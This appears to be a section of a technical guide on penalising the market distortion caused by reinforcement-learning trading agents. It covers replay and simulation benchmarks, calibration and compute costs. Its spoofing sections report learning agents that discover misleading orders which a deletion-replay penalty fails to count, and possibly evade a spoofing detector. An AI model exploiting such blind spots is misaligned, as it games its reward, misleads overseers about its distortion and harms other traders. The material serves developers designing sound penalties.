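An agent that expects to earn 20 basis points on a trade can tolerate an error of one basis point, but for a market maker earning one basis point per trade, that error is as large as the profit.

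If the agent is over the limit and the developer corrects the replay with an impact formula, the developer should add only the difference between the total impact given by the square-root law and the impact already in the replay. The law's total includes the effect of the shares the agent takes from the book, which a matching engine has already counted. The difference can be negative when other traders quickly refill the book.

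## Orders that are cancelled before they trade

The square-root law covers only orders that trade. A bid that is cancelled after ten seconds in the book can still move the price if other traders take it as a sign of demand. Spoofers profit from traders who act on that false signal (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020).

An order placed in good faith can have the same effect, and traders cancel most orders. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, cite a study of the US exchange Nasdaq in which traders cancelled 95 per cent of limit orders and the median order lasted less than a second.

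### What deletion leaves in the record

In the book from the earlier examples, 200 shares are for sale at 100.02 and 300 at 100.03, the best bid is 100.00 and the mid-price is 100.010. The agent posts a bid for 5,000 shares at 99.99. One trader sees it, expects the price to rise and buys the 200 shares at 100.02. Another bids 100.01. The mid-price is now 100.020, and the agent cancels its bid. If neither trader would have acted without the agent's bid, the true impact is 1 cent.

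Deletion replay removes two messages, the agent's bid and its cancellation. The purchase at 100.02 and the new bid at 100.01 stay in the record, so the mid-price in the replay also reaches 100.020. The estimated impact is zero both before and after the cancellation.

Deleting an order that never traded changes no trades in the replay, because incoming orders still match the same orders they matched in the record. The deletion changes the mid-price only while the agent's order is alone at the best price. At all other times the mechanical effect is zero, and the order's whole impact comes from other traders reacting to it. If the agent also sells shares at the higher price, deletion replay will count the mechanical effect of that sale but not the price rise that made it profitable.

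The exception is an order that sets the best quote. The bid at 585.50 in the first example raised the mid-price by 8.5 cents without anyone reacting, and replay would include that increase for as long as the bid stood. *Learning Unfair Trading* models pinging, in which a trader places an order between the best bid and the best ask and cancels it almost at once to find out whether hidden orders are waiting. But once such an order is cancelled, the replay estimate returns to zero, whatever other traders have done in the meantime. If the developer computes the penalty every ten seconds, an order that lasts a tenth of a second will usually fall between two measurements.

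In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) say that spoofers rarely post at the best price, because the order might trade there. They trained a neural network on orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict how the mid-price would move over the next second. Its inputs included the size and age of recent limit orders and their distance from the mid-price. They found distance so important that they consider detection methods inadequate if they ignore it. They applied the network to four days in December 2024 and found that 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market.

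That figure describes an opportunity to spoof and doesn't show that anyone meant to. The network also learned from ordinary order data, so some of the apparent response to large bids may be a response to news.

### Training market and benchmark

The training market and the benchmark, which is the method of estimating the price without the agent, determine whether an agent learns to place orders and cancel them before they trade. The training market determines whether these orders earn money, and the benchmark determines whether they reduce the agent's reward.

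| Training market | Benchmark | Does a misleading order earn money? | Does it bring a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replay | No | No |
| Traders react | The agent's orders deleted, all others kept | Yes | No, unless it sets the best quote |
| Traders react | The market rerun without the agent | Yes | Yes, if the simulated traders read the book |

In pure replay, the bid for 5,000 shares changes nobody's orders, so the agent sells its shares at the same price as it would without the bid. If each message carries a small charge, the bid loses money. The agent has no reason to learn spoofing, but it doesn't learn to avoid it either. If the firm then lets the agent keep learning in a real market but still uses deletion replay to compute the penalty, traders react to the agent's orders and the benchmark leaves out their reactions. This is the combination in the second row.

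That combination is the most dangerous. If the agent owns 1,000 shares and the bid lets it sell them for 1 cent more, it gains $10 and incurs no penalty for the bid at any value of λ. Raising λ can make the problem worse. It increases the penalty for moving the price through trades but not through displayed orders, so the agent has more reason to rely on displayed orders. The developer would see a low estimated distortion throughout training.

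With a rerun market as the benchmark, the estimated impact is the full cent. If the distortion lasts for ten steps, the penalty is 10λ cents and the extra profit is 1,000 cents, so λ must be above 100 to deter spoofing. For an agent that sells 10,000 shares at the higher price, λ must be above 1,000. The profit grows with the agent's position but the penalty does not, so the developer has to cap the position or set λ high enough for the largest position allowed.

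If a stop-now comparison measures prices as soon as the agent posts the bid, nobody has reacted yet, so the prices with and without it are equal. A new comparison started ten seconds later misses the bid's effect, because the bid is by then part of the agent's past and appears in both markets. The developer therefore has to compare the prices some time after each decision, or use a whole-episode comparison.

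A developer could also train the agent in replay and calculate the penalty from a separate pair of simulations. Misleading orders would then earn nothing and still reduce the agent's reward. The drawback is that the agent would learn about prices in a market that doesn't react to its orders.

The reconstruction by Leclère and colleagues would give the waiting bid some impact through its pricing rule, but would keep the purchase at 100.02 that the bid caused.

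### A learner that arrived at spoofing

Byrd trained his agent in a simulated market with traders who react, but without an estimate of what the price would have been without the agent. The market contained 500 zero-intelligence agents, 500 value agents and 10 order-book-imbalance agents, and only the order-book-imbalance agents looked at the orders waiting behind the best prices.

Byrd first added a hand-written spoofing agent and simulated 1,160 full trading days. The agent left out the manipulative part of its strategy on 200 of those days, and the rest covered 48 versions of the strategy for 20 days each. The order-book-imbalance agents lost money to the spoofer. Their losses grew with the size of the misleading orders up to a limit, and the agent with the fastest connection to the exchange lost the least. The value and zero-intelligence agents gained, which Byrd attributes to the order-book-imbalance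 agents no longer profiting at their expense.

He then replaced the hand-written agent with one that learned from profit alone. A version that could not cancel orders earned about 405 dollars a day and did not spoof. A version that could post and cancel bids learned to spoof, and earned about 24,000 to 121,000 dollars a day, depending on the size of its bids.

The table gives the average daily profit per agent in dollars. The row for the unrestricted learner uses the largest bids Byrd tested.

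| Experimental agent | Its own profit | Nine slower imbalance agents, each | Fastest imbalance agent | Value agents, each | Zero-intelligence agents, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 | −30 | 55 |
| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Learner with recogniser | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 | 263 | 1,268 |

The profits and losses in each row almost cancel out when multiplied by the number of agents in each group. With the unrestricted learner in the market, the ten imbalance agents together lost about 7 million dollars a day. The learner gained less than 1 per cent of that, and the rest went to a thousand traders who took no part in the spoofing. An agent's profit can therefore be a very poor guide to how much it has disturbed the market.

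Byrd's remedy, the network that detects spoofing and reduces the reward for it, does not use a no-agent price. The final version's only inputs are whether each of the last twenty actions was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buying or selling side. When the network was included in the reward, its average output fell from 0.755 to 0.072.

The losses in the table leave some doubt that the agent had stopped misleading other traders. Each of the nine slower imbalance agents still lost about 52 times as much as it did against the honest strategy, and the same groups of traders gained. The learner may have found a legitimate way to profit from waiting orders, or it may have kept misleading the imbalance agents in a pattern the network did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage what the network detects. A paired run without the agent's unfilled orders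 would help to settle this by showing how far those orders moved the price.

The agent found the strategy by itself, but Byrd had supplied the traders who made it profitable. The earlier *Learning Unfair Trading* assumed more. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that its model had the effect of manipulation built in, so its agent only had to learn when to manipulate. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) concluded that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning to manipulate the order book. In their model, the manipulation is unintentional and arises only from a particular sequence of actions, so it is hard to prevent by banning any one action.

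### Measuring the effect with paired runs

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, compared prices with and without misleading orders. Their simulated markets had 28 or 65 background traders, who used either zero-intelligence strategies or heuristic belief learning, which takes other traders' recent orders into account. Traders using belief learning treat a large unfilled bid as one that sellers have rejected, so they estimate that buyers need to offer more, and they bid higher.

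Wang and Wellman studied nine environments, which differed in how much the fundamental value moved and how accurately traders observed it. In each, they searched for mixes of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching to another of the eleven available strategies. They then added a spoofer that kept a bid for 200 units just behind the best bid, in markets where the average number of units waiting on each side was only 12 or 30. The simulated spoofer could move its bid instantly, so the bid never traded.

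Each setting had 20,000 pairs of simulations, one with the spoofer and one without. Both runs in a pair used the same fundamental value and the same background traders, with identical arrival times and private valuations. Transaction prices rose after the spoofer arrived in every setting that included belief learners, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. Where belief learners outnumbered zero-intelligence traders, the gap between the paired prices kept widening for much of the run, because the belief learners took each other's higher bids as confirmation. The gap shrank where belief learners were in the minority. Deletion replay would have shown practically zero impact in all these settings, because the misleading bid never traded and stayed behind the best price.

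In the follow-up study by Wang and colleagues, as in Byrd's simulations, traders who read the order book lost and those who ignored it gained. With 28 traders, the combined gains from trade of the belief learners, who read the book, fell by 184 on average, and those of the zero-intelligence traders, who ignore it, rose by 19. With 65 traders, the fall was 238 and the rise was 40. The net loss was about 0.9 per cent of the largest possible gains from trade in the smaller market and 0.5 per cent in the larger one.

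The spoofer gained little from the misleading orders. In the smaller market, a trader who bought one unit at a low price and sold it later earned an average of 206.1 with misleading orders and 201.8 without them. In the larger market, the averages were 50.5 with them and 46.3 without. Most of the profit came from the price returning to its long-run mean. A fairly small λ might remove the incentive to spoof in markets like these, provided the benchmark includes the distortion.

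Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the exchange hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the book from all traders. The price rise became much smaller, which is good evidence that the misleading bids raise the price because other traders can see them. But hiding prices also gave belief learners less information, and with more levels hidden, far fewer traders found belief learning worthwhile.

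*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study from the same research group, shows how much the result depends on who else is in the market. It simulated 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 belief learners and a market maker, and averaged the results over 40,000 runs. The same kind of spoofing raised the mid-price substantially when the market maker's orders were sparse and far from the asset's value, but hardly at all when it kept many orders close to that value. The market maker's offers to sell counteracted the misleading bid by giving the belief learners evidence that lower prices were available and by competing with the spoofer's own sales.

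One of the three spoofers that Gu and colleagues tested lowered the mid-price. It posted the usual large bid but also offered shares very cheaply, and the cheap offers affected the belief learners more than the bid did. A distortion penalty counts movements in either direction, so it would include this fall. But if the two effects cancelled out, the penalty would be close to zero even though the orders were still misleading other traders.

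### When no simulated trader reads the book

A simulation can miss the effect of cancelled orders as completely as replay does. In two of the 28-trader environments that Wang and Wellman studied, all the traders settled on zero-intelligence strategies, which spoofing does not affect.

The traders in the mix that Vyetrenko and colleagues used for their market impact experiment also ignore orders behind the best bid and ask, so a bid that waits there and never trades changes nobody's behaviour. A properly aligned paired run would give an impact of exactly zero, however large the bid. By contrast, the simulated order flow in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* reacts to imbalances in the book, so a waiting order can affect what other traders do.

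Once some traders do read the book, their number sets the size of the effect. Suppose that m traders each push the price up by b cents a minute while the bid is on display, and that the rest of the market closes a fraction k of the gap each minute. The gap d then follows

d(t+1) = (1 − k) d(t) + m b,

and it levels off at m b / k. With b = 0.02 and k = 0.05, ten book readers produce a lasting distortion of 4 cents and twenty produce 8 cents. With k = 0.20, the figures are 1 cent and 2 cents. Real reactions are unlikely to add up so neatly, but a developer who doubles the number of book readers in a simulation should expect a much larger estimate.

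The studies do not agree on the share of traders who read the order book. Book readers made up about 1 per cent of the background traders in Byrd's market and half of the 24 belief-learning and zero-intelligence traders in the market of Gu and colleagues. Wang and Wellman's method is less arbitrary because its traders read the book only if doing so is profitable. It also allows traders to adapt to spoofing. When spoofing was present from the start, fewer traders used belief learning, but some still did in most environments. The resulting share still depends on the environment and on the eleven strategies available to traders.

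A developer can at least check that the simulation can show the effect, by posting a large test order behind the best price and seeing whether other traders respond. Repeating the test with different numbers of book readers gives a range for the estimate. If there are too few book readers, the agent can mislead real traders while losing little reward, and if there are too many, the penalty discourages even a market maker's ordinary quotes.

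## Does a simulated market react as a real one does?

A developer who doesn't know how many book readers to put in a simulated market can try to estimate the number by calibration, which means adjusting the simulated traders until their market resembles a recording of a real one. This can work for features that appear in the record, such as volatility and trading volume. Reactions to the agent are harder to calibrate because they appear only in records of markets where the agent traded, and there they are mixed with everything else that happened.

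### Fitting simulated traders to a record

Jericevich, Chang and Gebbie (2021), in *Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine*, calibrated a simulated market to one hour of trading in Naspers shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. They summarised the real price changes in nine statistics, such as their standard deviation and how often extreme changes occurred. They then searched for the values of five parameters, one of them the ratio of traders who post limit orders to traders who send market orders, that minimised

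error = (m − m̃)ᵀ W (m − m̃).

Here m is the list of real statistics, m̃ is the list of simulated ones, and W gives more weight to the statistics that the data determine most precisely.

Even the best fit missed some of its targets. The Hurst exponent, which measures whether price changes tend to continue (above 0.5) or reverse (below 0.5), was 0.23 in the real data and 0.53 in the simulation, so the simulation didn't reproduce the real price's tendency to reverse.

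Jericevich and colleagues add that usually no single set of parameters fits a given record best. They argue that without a single best fit, nobody can claim that a change in the model shows what the same change would do in the market. Their argument applies to removing the trading agent from a simulation to estimate the price without it.

Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, calibrated six parameters of one model to a week of one-minute prices for Anglo American shares. They repeated the search 20 times from different starting points, and the searches ended at different parameter values with similar errors. One parameter sets how much further from the best price traders place limit orders when buying or selling dominates. It averaged about 16 over the 20 searches, but was 33 in the set with the smallest error. It also affects how far a large purchase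 moves the price.

They concluded that data can pin down parameters that describe the order book, but that parameters describing only traders' behaviour remain problematic. In a different model they had tested earlier, the parameters they couldn't pin down included the number of high-frequency traders, which the model's designers had varied to study flash crashes.

### Identical prices, different impact

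Two simulated markets can produce price changes with identical statistics and still give different estimates of the agent's impact. In the simple market used earlier, traders close a fraction k of the gap between the price and the fundamental value each minute, and other events add random noise. Suppose the minute-by-minute changes in fundamental value are normally distributed with a variance of 1 (in square cents), and the noise is also normal, with a variance of 1 − k.

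In the long run, the gap between value and price then has a variance of 1/k. Each price change is k times the gap plus the noise, so its variance is k² × (1/k) + (1 − k) = 1, whatever k is. Successive price changes are also independent, because two effects cancel exactly at this level of noise. Traders partly reverse each noise movement, which tends to turn the price back, but they respond to news only gradually, which tends to keep the price moving in the same direction.

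| | k = 0.05 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one-minute price changes | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Correlation between successive changes | 0 | 0 |
| Impact ten minutes after the agent raises the price by 10 cents | 6.0 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Estimated no-agent price at that moment, if the actual price is 100.100 | 100.040 | 100.089 |
| Impact summed over all later minutes | 200 cents | 50 cents |

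No amount of price data from a market without the agent could show which value of k is right, yet the total penalty is four times as large with one value as with the other.

Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, and *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data* (2025) identifies it as the reason simulators are hard to calibrate to such data. Wang, Ren and Yang (2024), in *Alleviating Non-identifiability*, give the example of a simulated flash crash that fits the record equally well whether it is caused by heavy selling through market orders or by mass cancellation of limit orders. A developer who removed one trader could get a different price from each version.

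Their remedy is to match more statistics at once and to judge each set of parameters by its worst match. They generated a target market from known parameters, then tried 10,000 combinations of two of them, the rates of limit orders and market orders. Many combinations matched the target's mid-price, but only the true one also matched its traded volume, returns and gap between bid and ask.

This is useful evidence for calibrating to more than prices, but the test was easy because the target came from the same model and the other four parameters were already at their true values. Real data do not come from this model. In the model, the chance that a market order is a purchase follows a random path that does not depend on the price, so no choice of parameters would make more traders send market orders to sell after the agent had pushed the price up.

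Matching general features of markets is even weaker evidence that a simulation reacts as a real market does. Researchers often check a simulation against stylised facts, patterns found in most markets, such as the clustering of volatile periods. *Agent-based model of information diffusion in the limit order book trading* (2025) reproduced several by letting traders with very simple rules influence one another through a network. It says this mechanism is probably not the main cause of these patterns in real markets, and that simulations with different types of trader also reproduce some of them. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) says that parameter sets that produce the same stylised facts do not necessarily predict the same changes in the market.

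*Agentic Limit Order Books* shows how much the mix of traders can matter. The study varied the number of liquidity-providing traders and how many price levels they could see, then compared prices with and without a single purchase of 200 units. When mid-price volatility was below about 4.2 ticks, the purchase's impact on the price faded. At that threshold the impact was permanent, and above it the purchase set off a cascade that kept moving the price. Because these markets differ in volatility, calibration could distinguish most of them. Near the threshold, though, a small error in matching volatility would turn an impact that fades into one that grows.

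### Realism with nobody else in the market

Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, distinguish two kinds of realism. Realism in isolation means that a simulator's output has the right statistics when no outside agent trades. Interactive realism means that it also responds realistically when one does. Replay is perfectly realistic in isolation, since its output is the record itself, but it doesn't respond at all. A simulator can therefore match real spreads, volumes and returns perfectly and still have a reaction effect of zero.

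Keeping a simulator close to the historical record can make its response to an agent less realistic. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that compares its order book with the historical one at regular checkpoints. It treats any difference as the result of missing orders and adds orders to remove it. This keeps the simulated price within a few ticks of the real one over an hour. If a developer left the correction on while an agent traded, it would also work to remove the agent's impact, and the penalty would be too weak and too brief.

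Coletta and colleagues studied a neural order-flow generator, a network that produces the next order from the recent state of the market and some random numbers. It is trained alongside a second network that classifies orders as real or generated, until the second network can no longer do so reliably. The agent's orders become part of the recent market state, so later generated orders can respond to them. They ran simulations with and without a metaorder and found the price paths plausible, but limit orders unexpectedly moved the price more than market orders did. A penalty computed in this market could therefore lead an agent to post fewer quotes and send more market orders.

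They also found that a very crude market-making strategy could earn consistently large profits from the generator. Even if the estimated impact is right, when a simulator pays the agent too much for a trade, a penalty of λ per cent of distortion that would deter the trade in a real market no longer deters it.

One reason to expect such errors is that purchases and news often occur together in the training data, so the network may respond to the agent's purchases as if they were a sign of news. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) addresses a related problem, building an approximation that takes much less computation than the full simulation. It argues that the approximation should be trained on runs that include interventions, because interventions change the distribution of outcomes. For a real market, the equivalent data would be a firm's own randomly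 timed orders.

### Injecting metaorders into generated markets

Nigmatulin and colleagues built the LOB-Impact Benchmark, published in November 2026, to test reactions directly. They tested five neural generators with 55 to 120 million parameters, each trained to predict the next order message from earlier ones. The training data covered eight US shares from January 2022 to December 2025. The tests used January 2026 data for AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Electronic Arts, the last of which was not in the training data.

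The benchmark has three phases:

1. The generator runs freely, which shows whether its price drifts when nobody intervenes.
2. The program injects a metaorder of 100 market orders, each of the median size for that share (17 to 31 shares), and records the price after each one.
3. In separate runs, it injects only ten orders and then stops, and follows the price for ten times as long as the ten orders took.

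The injected orders make up 10 per cent of all market orders while the metaorder runs. For AMD, about 2.3 per cent of messages are market orders, so the generator produces about 400 messages, nine of them market orders, between injections. A full metaorder therefore takes about 40,000 messages. For each share and phase, Nigmatulin and colleagues ran 1,024 simulations with purchases and 1,024 with sales, spread over 20 trading days.

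They took half the difference between the average price movements after purchases and after sales, which removes any drift common to both. Suppose the price drifts down by 100 ticks, and a metaorder raises it by 20 if it is a purchase or lowers it by 20 if it is a sale. The price then ends 80 ticks lower after purchases and 120 lower after sales, and half the difference is 20, the metaorder's actual effect.

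The second phase also has a blind control, which repeats each simulation from the same starting data and random seed. The injected orders still trade in the book, but the program excludes them from the generator's inputs. The generator therefore produces the same orders as it would without the metaorder, so the blind run measures the mechanical effect, P(a, r(0)) − P(0, r(0)). Any further impact in the normal run comes from the generator's reaction.

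Nigmatulin and colleagues then fitted the curve I = a q^δ, where q is the number of shares traded so far divided by daily volume, and δ (delta) is 0.5 under the square-root law. They reported an exponent only if the data clearly favoured one. In 500 trials on data with no impact, the test never found a law.

### Too much impact, or almost none

The table gives the results for AMD. The amplitude is the constant Y from the square-root law, measured at the end of the metaorder.

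| Simulator | Exponent δ | Amplitude Y | Impact left at the end, as a share of the peak | Resulting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | |
| Plain replay | no law | | | Far too weak |
| Replay with a permanent curve | 0.81 | 1.46 | 0.95 | About three times too strong, hardly fades |
| Replay with a power-law curve | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 | About twice too strong, fades too little |
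| Replay with an exponential curve | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.81 | About twice too strong, fades too little |
| Two zero-intelligence models | no law | | | Far too weak |
| Hawkes model | no law | | | Far too weak |
| Queue-reactive model | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.12 | About a fifth of the right size, doesn't fade |
| Five neural generators | 0.66 to 0.93 | 2.2 to 8.6 | 0.88 to 1.36 | Four to seventeen times too strong, no credible fading |

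Plain replay showed no impact law on any of the five shares. Each injected order was small, and hundreds of recorded messages followed it, so the price could recover before the next injection.

The zero-intelligence models are simpler than the ABIDES traders of the same name. Orders arrive at random, at rates that depend on their distance from the mid-price, and no trader has a valuation or remembers past trades. In one of the two models, recent price changes also affect whether the next order is to buy or sell, but neither model showed a law. The Hawkes model produced no reliable law for any share.

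All five neural generators produced an impact law on every share, with exponents from 0.63 to 1.21. None of the 25 exponents is statistically compatible with 0.5, the exponent of the square-root law. Multiplying the size of a metaorder by ten multiplies its impact by 3.2 under the square-root law, by 4.3 at an exponent of 0.63 and by 16 at 1.21. At an exponent above 1, each further purchase adds more impact than the one before, whereas in a real market it adds less. An agent trained in such a simulation could therefore learn to abandon a large order that real traders would have absorbed.

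The amplitudes were also too large. A full metaorder moved the simulated price of AMD by 17 to 70 basis points. The generators exaggerate impact by a factor of about 3 to 10 even when compared with the higher value of 0.84 that Sato and Kanazawa found in Tokyo. The amplitudes for Electronic Arts ranged from 12 to 50, which is a reason for a developer to be especially wary of using a generator on a share it wasn't trained on.

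A developer can't correct this by dividing every penalty by the same number. One generator had an exponent of 0.79 on AMD and an amplitude of 4, eight times the real value of 0.5. If its curve holds for the whole metaorder, the simulated impact is about twice the real impact after the first order, about four times after ten and eight times after 100.

In all 25 cases, the peak impact in the normal run was at least three times that in the blind control, and in 16 of them it was more than ten times. The generator's reaction therefore caused at least two-thirds of the impact, and often over nine-tenths. Because the generators overreact, these shares don't show how much of a real metaorder's impact replay would miss.

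### Impact that doesn't fade

After the ten-order metaorders, the price of AMD stayed above its peak with four of the five generators, whereas a real price would have lost about half of the rise. With the fifth, it fell to 88 per cent of the peak, but that generator's price also fell by 127 ticks on average without a metaorder, so the decline may be unrelated to recovery. For the other shares too, the largest declines came from generators whose prices drifted heavily.

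If an agent is penalised at regular intervals after it stops trading, a simulated price that stays at its peak inflates the penalty further. Under the decay curve that Bucci and colleagues fitted to US metaorders, the average impact over ten execution periods is 57 per cent of the peak, so a price that stays at the peak gives 1.75 times the penalty. With a peak that is also four times too high, the total penalty is about seven times what it should be.

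The curves added to replay faded only a little more. Most of the temporary effect of earlier orders had gone by the time each new one arrived, so the peak consisted largely of the permanent part. The fall was close to what the formulas predict for orders spaced this far apart, so it reflects the curves that Nigmatulin and colleagues chose, and a developer can learn nothing from it about real traders.

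Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame short memory for the neural generators' failure. To bring the price back, a generator needs some record of its level before the metaorder. Three of the models had 500 messages of context, little more than the gap between two injected orders in AMD, and two had 4,000, which covers about ten of the 100 injected orders. The longer context didn't help, but it is still too short to settle the question. The generators may also be responding to the agent's orders as if they reflected news. This is unlikely to explain the whole excess, because news affects measurements of real metaorders too.

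### Drift, and the value of statistical scores

Every neural generator drifted when it ran freely. Over the length of one metaorder in AMD, the generators' average price movements ranged from a rise of 9 ticks to a fall of 251 ticks, or $2.51 a share. One generator's price for Alphabet fell by 879 ticks. Drift largely cancels in a paired run because it affects the prices both with and without the agent. A developer who instead compared the generated price with the recorded one would count all the drift as the agent's impact. Even with a paired run, the agent could learn to sell short and profit from a fall that has no counterpart in the real market.

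Scores for statistical realism do not reliably identify the generators that react best. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked the simulators twice, once by how closely their output matched real data and once by how close their exponents were to 0.5. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 on Alphabet and −0.71 on Microsoft. On AMD, the generator whose output was closest to the data had an amplitude of 7.7, while one that matched noticeably less well had an amplitude of 2.2. Plain replay scored better than both, although it has no impact law.

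The benchmark tests only one order size, one rate of trading and one month of data. All the injected orders execute immediately, so it can't show how a generator reacts to a bid that waits and is then cancelled. None of the 13 simulators was a market of programmed traders like ABIDES. The benchmark accepts any program that produces order messages, so a developer could use it to test whether calibrated agent-based simulations do better or worse than the neural generators.

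### Building the missing reaction in

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* takes a more direct approach and adds the reaction by hand. The study fitted a queue-reactive model to two years of data for Pfizer shares and simulated 1,000 hours of trading. The model matched the mix of order types, the average volatility and the distribution of ordinary five-minute returns. But the impact of a metaorder in the model grew in proportion to the metaorder's size.

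The running total of recent trades that the study adds, which brings the price partway back after a metaorder, is

φ(t) = Σ G(t − tₖ) εₖ √Vₖ, with G(s) = (1 + s/50)^(−3/2),

where tₖ is the time of a trade in seconds, Vₖ is its size, and εₖ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. When φ (phi) is positive, the model multiplies the weight of sales by e^(0.036φ). At φ = 10, for example, sales become about 43 per cent more likely relative to other events. The effect of each trade on φ falls to about a third after 50 seconds.

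The value 0.036 was fitted to reproduce a chosen impact curve as closely as possible, so the realistic shape of the simulated impact is not evidence for the model. In the target curve, 41 per cent of the peak impact remains ten minutes after a ten-minute metaorder, and 21 per cent after 50 minutes. Bucci and colleagues' formula for the measured decay gives 72 and 54 per cent if trading is steady. Over those 50 minutes, a simulation that matched its target would give about half the penalty that the formula implies. The study presents its target as an illustration, and a firm with records of its own metaorders could fit the model to those instead.

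Including impact changed which strategies looked profitable. For one simulated strategy that traded on a price forecast, profit kept rising as the study allowed larger positions without impact, but levelled off or fell at large enough positions when impact was included.

In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI 2026), Zhang and Yu tried to learn from prices how a market reacts. They divided minute-by-minute data for a Nasdaq-100 fund into rising and falling periods and trained ten small neural networks as traders, each on a different period. Each network learned to copy a trader with perfect foresight, who buys before large rises and sells before large falls. Another network combined the ten traders' decisions into the next price change. They trained this network to reproduce historical prices, then added a learning agent to the simulated market.

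Over 12 test periods, the agent earned 1.98 per cent on average, against 0.96 per cent for buying and holding the fund, and its largest losses were about half as big. These results show that training in the simulated market produced a more cautious strategy, but they don't test the market's reactions, because the tests used historical prices that the agent couldn't move. Zhang and Yu's simulator has no order book or market makers, and they report no comparison with measured price impact, so their evaluation can't show whether a penalty computed in the simulator is too strong or too weak.

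### Counterfactuals about the market

Some recent generators produce what their designers call counterfactual order books, but "counterfactual" can refer to different market conditions rather than the market's reaction to a trade. In *DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026), the user chooses the price trend, the volatility, the number of shares on offer, and the balance between the two sides of the book, and the model generates the next 32 seconds of the book under those conditions. It can show what a calm morning might have looked like with twice the volatility, which is useful for testing a strategy in rare conditions.

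A developer can't use it to remove an agent, because the agent isn't one of the four conditions, and removing the agent would change all four by unknown amounts. Wang and Ventre define one condition, the trend, as the total change in the mid-price over the period, so a developer who wanted the no-agent price would first have to enter how much that price changed.

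## What each estimate costs during training

Training an agent without a distortion penalty takes one run of the market per episode. Adding the penalty requires an estimate of the price without the agent, and the number of extra runs depends on the method. Replaying a record of the market without the agent needs none. Comparing each decision with what would have happened if the agent had stopped trading at that moment needs about 500 extra runs for an episode with 1,000 decisions.

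### Storing the no-agent price

To build an agent-free record, the developer replays each day once without the agent and stores the prices. Mohl and colleagues trained on a year of Amazon data containing about 400 million orders, in steps of 100 orders. Storing one 4-byte price for each of the 4 million steps would take 16 megabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the orders.

The saved prices should come from the matching engine used in training, not directly from the exchange's data. The engine in those experiments held at most 100 orders on each side of the book and started each episode from a snapshot, so its mid-price could drift slightly from the real one. If the developer compared the engine's mid-price with the real one, an agent that sent no orders would be penalised for the engine's errors.

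Deletion replay takes one extra run for each recorded episode, with the agent's old orders removed. The result doesn't depend on what the agent does in later training, so the developer can save it too.

In a simulated market, the run without the agent depends on the random seed and the background traders, but not on the agent's policy. The developer can therefore run each seed once without the agent and reuse the saved prices whenever that seed comes up again. In ABIDES, Byrd and colleagues give each trader a separate random stream, which keeps the saved run comparable with later ones.

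Suppose training takes 10,000 episodes and uses 500 seeds. Running the simulation once per seed without the agent adds 500 runs, or 5 per cent more simulation work. If every episode has a new seed, each also needs its own run without the agent, which doubles the work.

The drawback of this saving is that the agent sees each of the 500 simulated days about twenty times and may learn the price movements of those particular days. The developer can check for this by testing the agent on seeds not used in training. If it does much worse on them, the developer can train it on 2,000 seeds instead, which would add only 20 per cent to the work.

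The developer should save the clock time with each price, because some simulators define a step as a fixed number of orders, and the agent's trading can change how quickly orders arrive. The hundredth step might then fall at 10:02 in one run and 10:03 in the other, and the penalty would include a minute of ordinary price movement.

### When the other traders are learning too

Saved runs without the trading agent go out of date as soon as another trader's policy changes. In the main experiments by Mohl and colleagues, a market maker learned alongside an execution agent, which had to buy or sell a set number of shares. The market maker is still present when the execution agent is removed, and it behaves differently after each update, so the developer needs a new run without the execution agent for every episode.

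If both agents have a distortion penalty, each episode takes three runs: one with both agents, one without the market maker and one without the execution agent. With ten learning agents of each type, each episode takes 21 runs.

Training the agents one at a time avoids most of this work. In each round, PyMarketSim, a simulator with programmed and learning traders, trains one agent against opponents whose strategies are fixed, then freezes the new strategy and adds it to the pool of possible opponents. The developer has to replace saved runs only when the opponents change, not during a round. However, the agents never adapt to each other during a round.

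To let the agents learn simultaneously, a developer could refresh the saved runs at intervals, for example every hundred updates. Between refreshes, the penalty would also include any price change caused by the other agents' learning. This error should be small late in training, when policies change slowly, but could be large at the start.

### A new branch at every decision

In a stop-now comparison, the developer copies the market at each decision and runs the copy to the end of the episode with no further orders from the agent. With 1,000 decisions, the first copy runs for the whole episode and the last for a single step, so the average is about half an episode. Running all 1,000 copies takes about as much simulation as 500 full episodes.

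None of these runs can be reused in later episodes, because each copy includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. When the policy changes, the agent reaches different positions and its actions produce a different order book.

Copying the market in a replay takes little memory. Frey and colleagues store each order as six numbers, so a book with room for 100 orders on each side takes 1,200 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes. Besides the book, the only market state to copy is the program's place in the record. An agent-based simulation also has to copy every trader's holdings and beliefs, the undelivered messages and the state of each random number generator.

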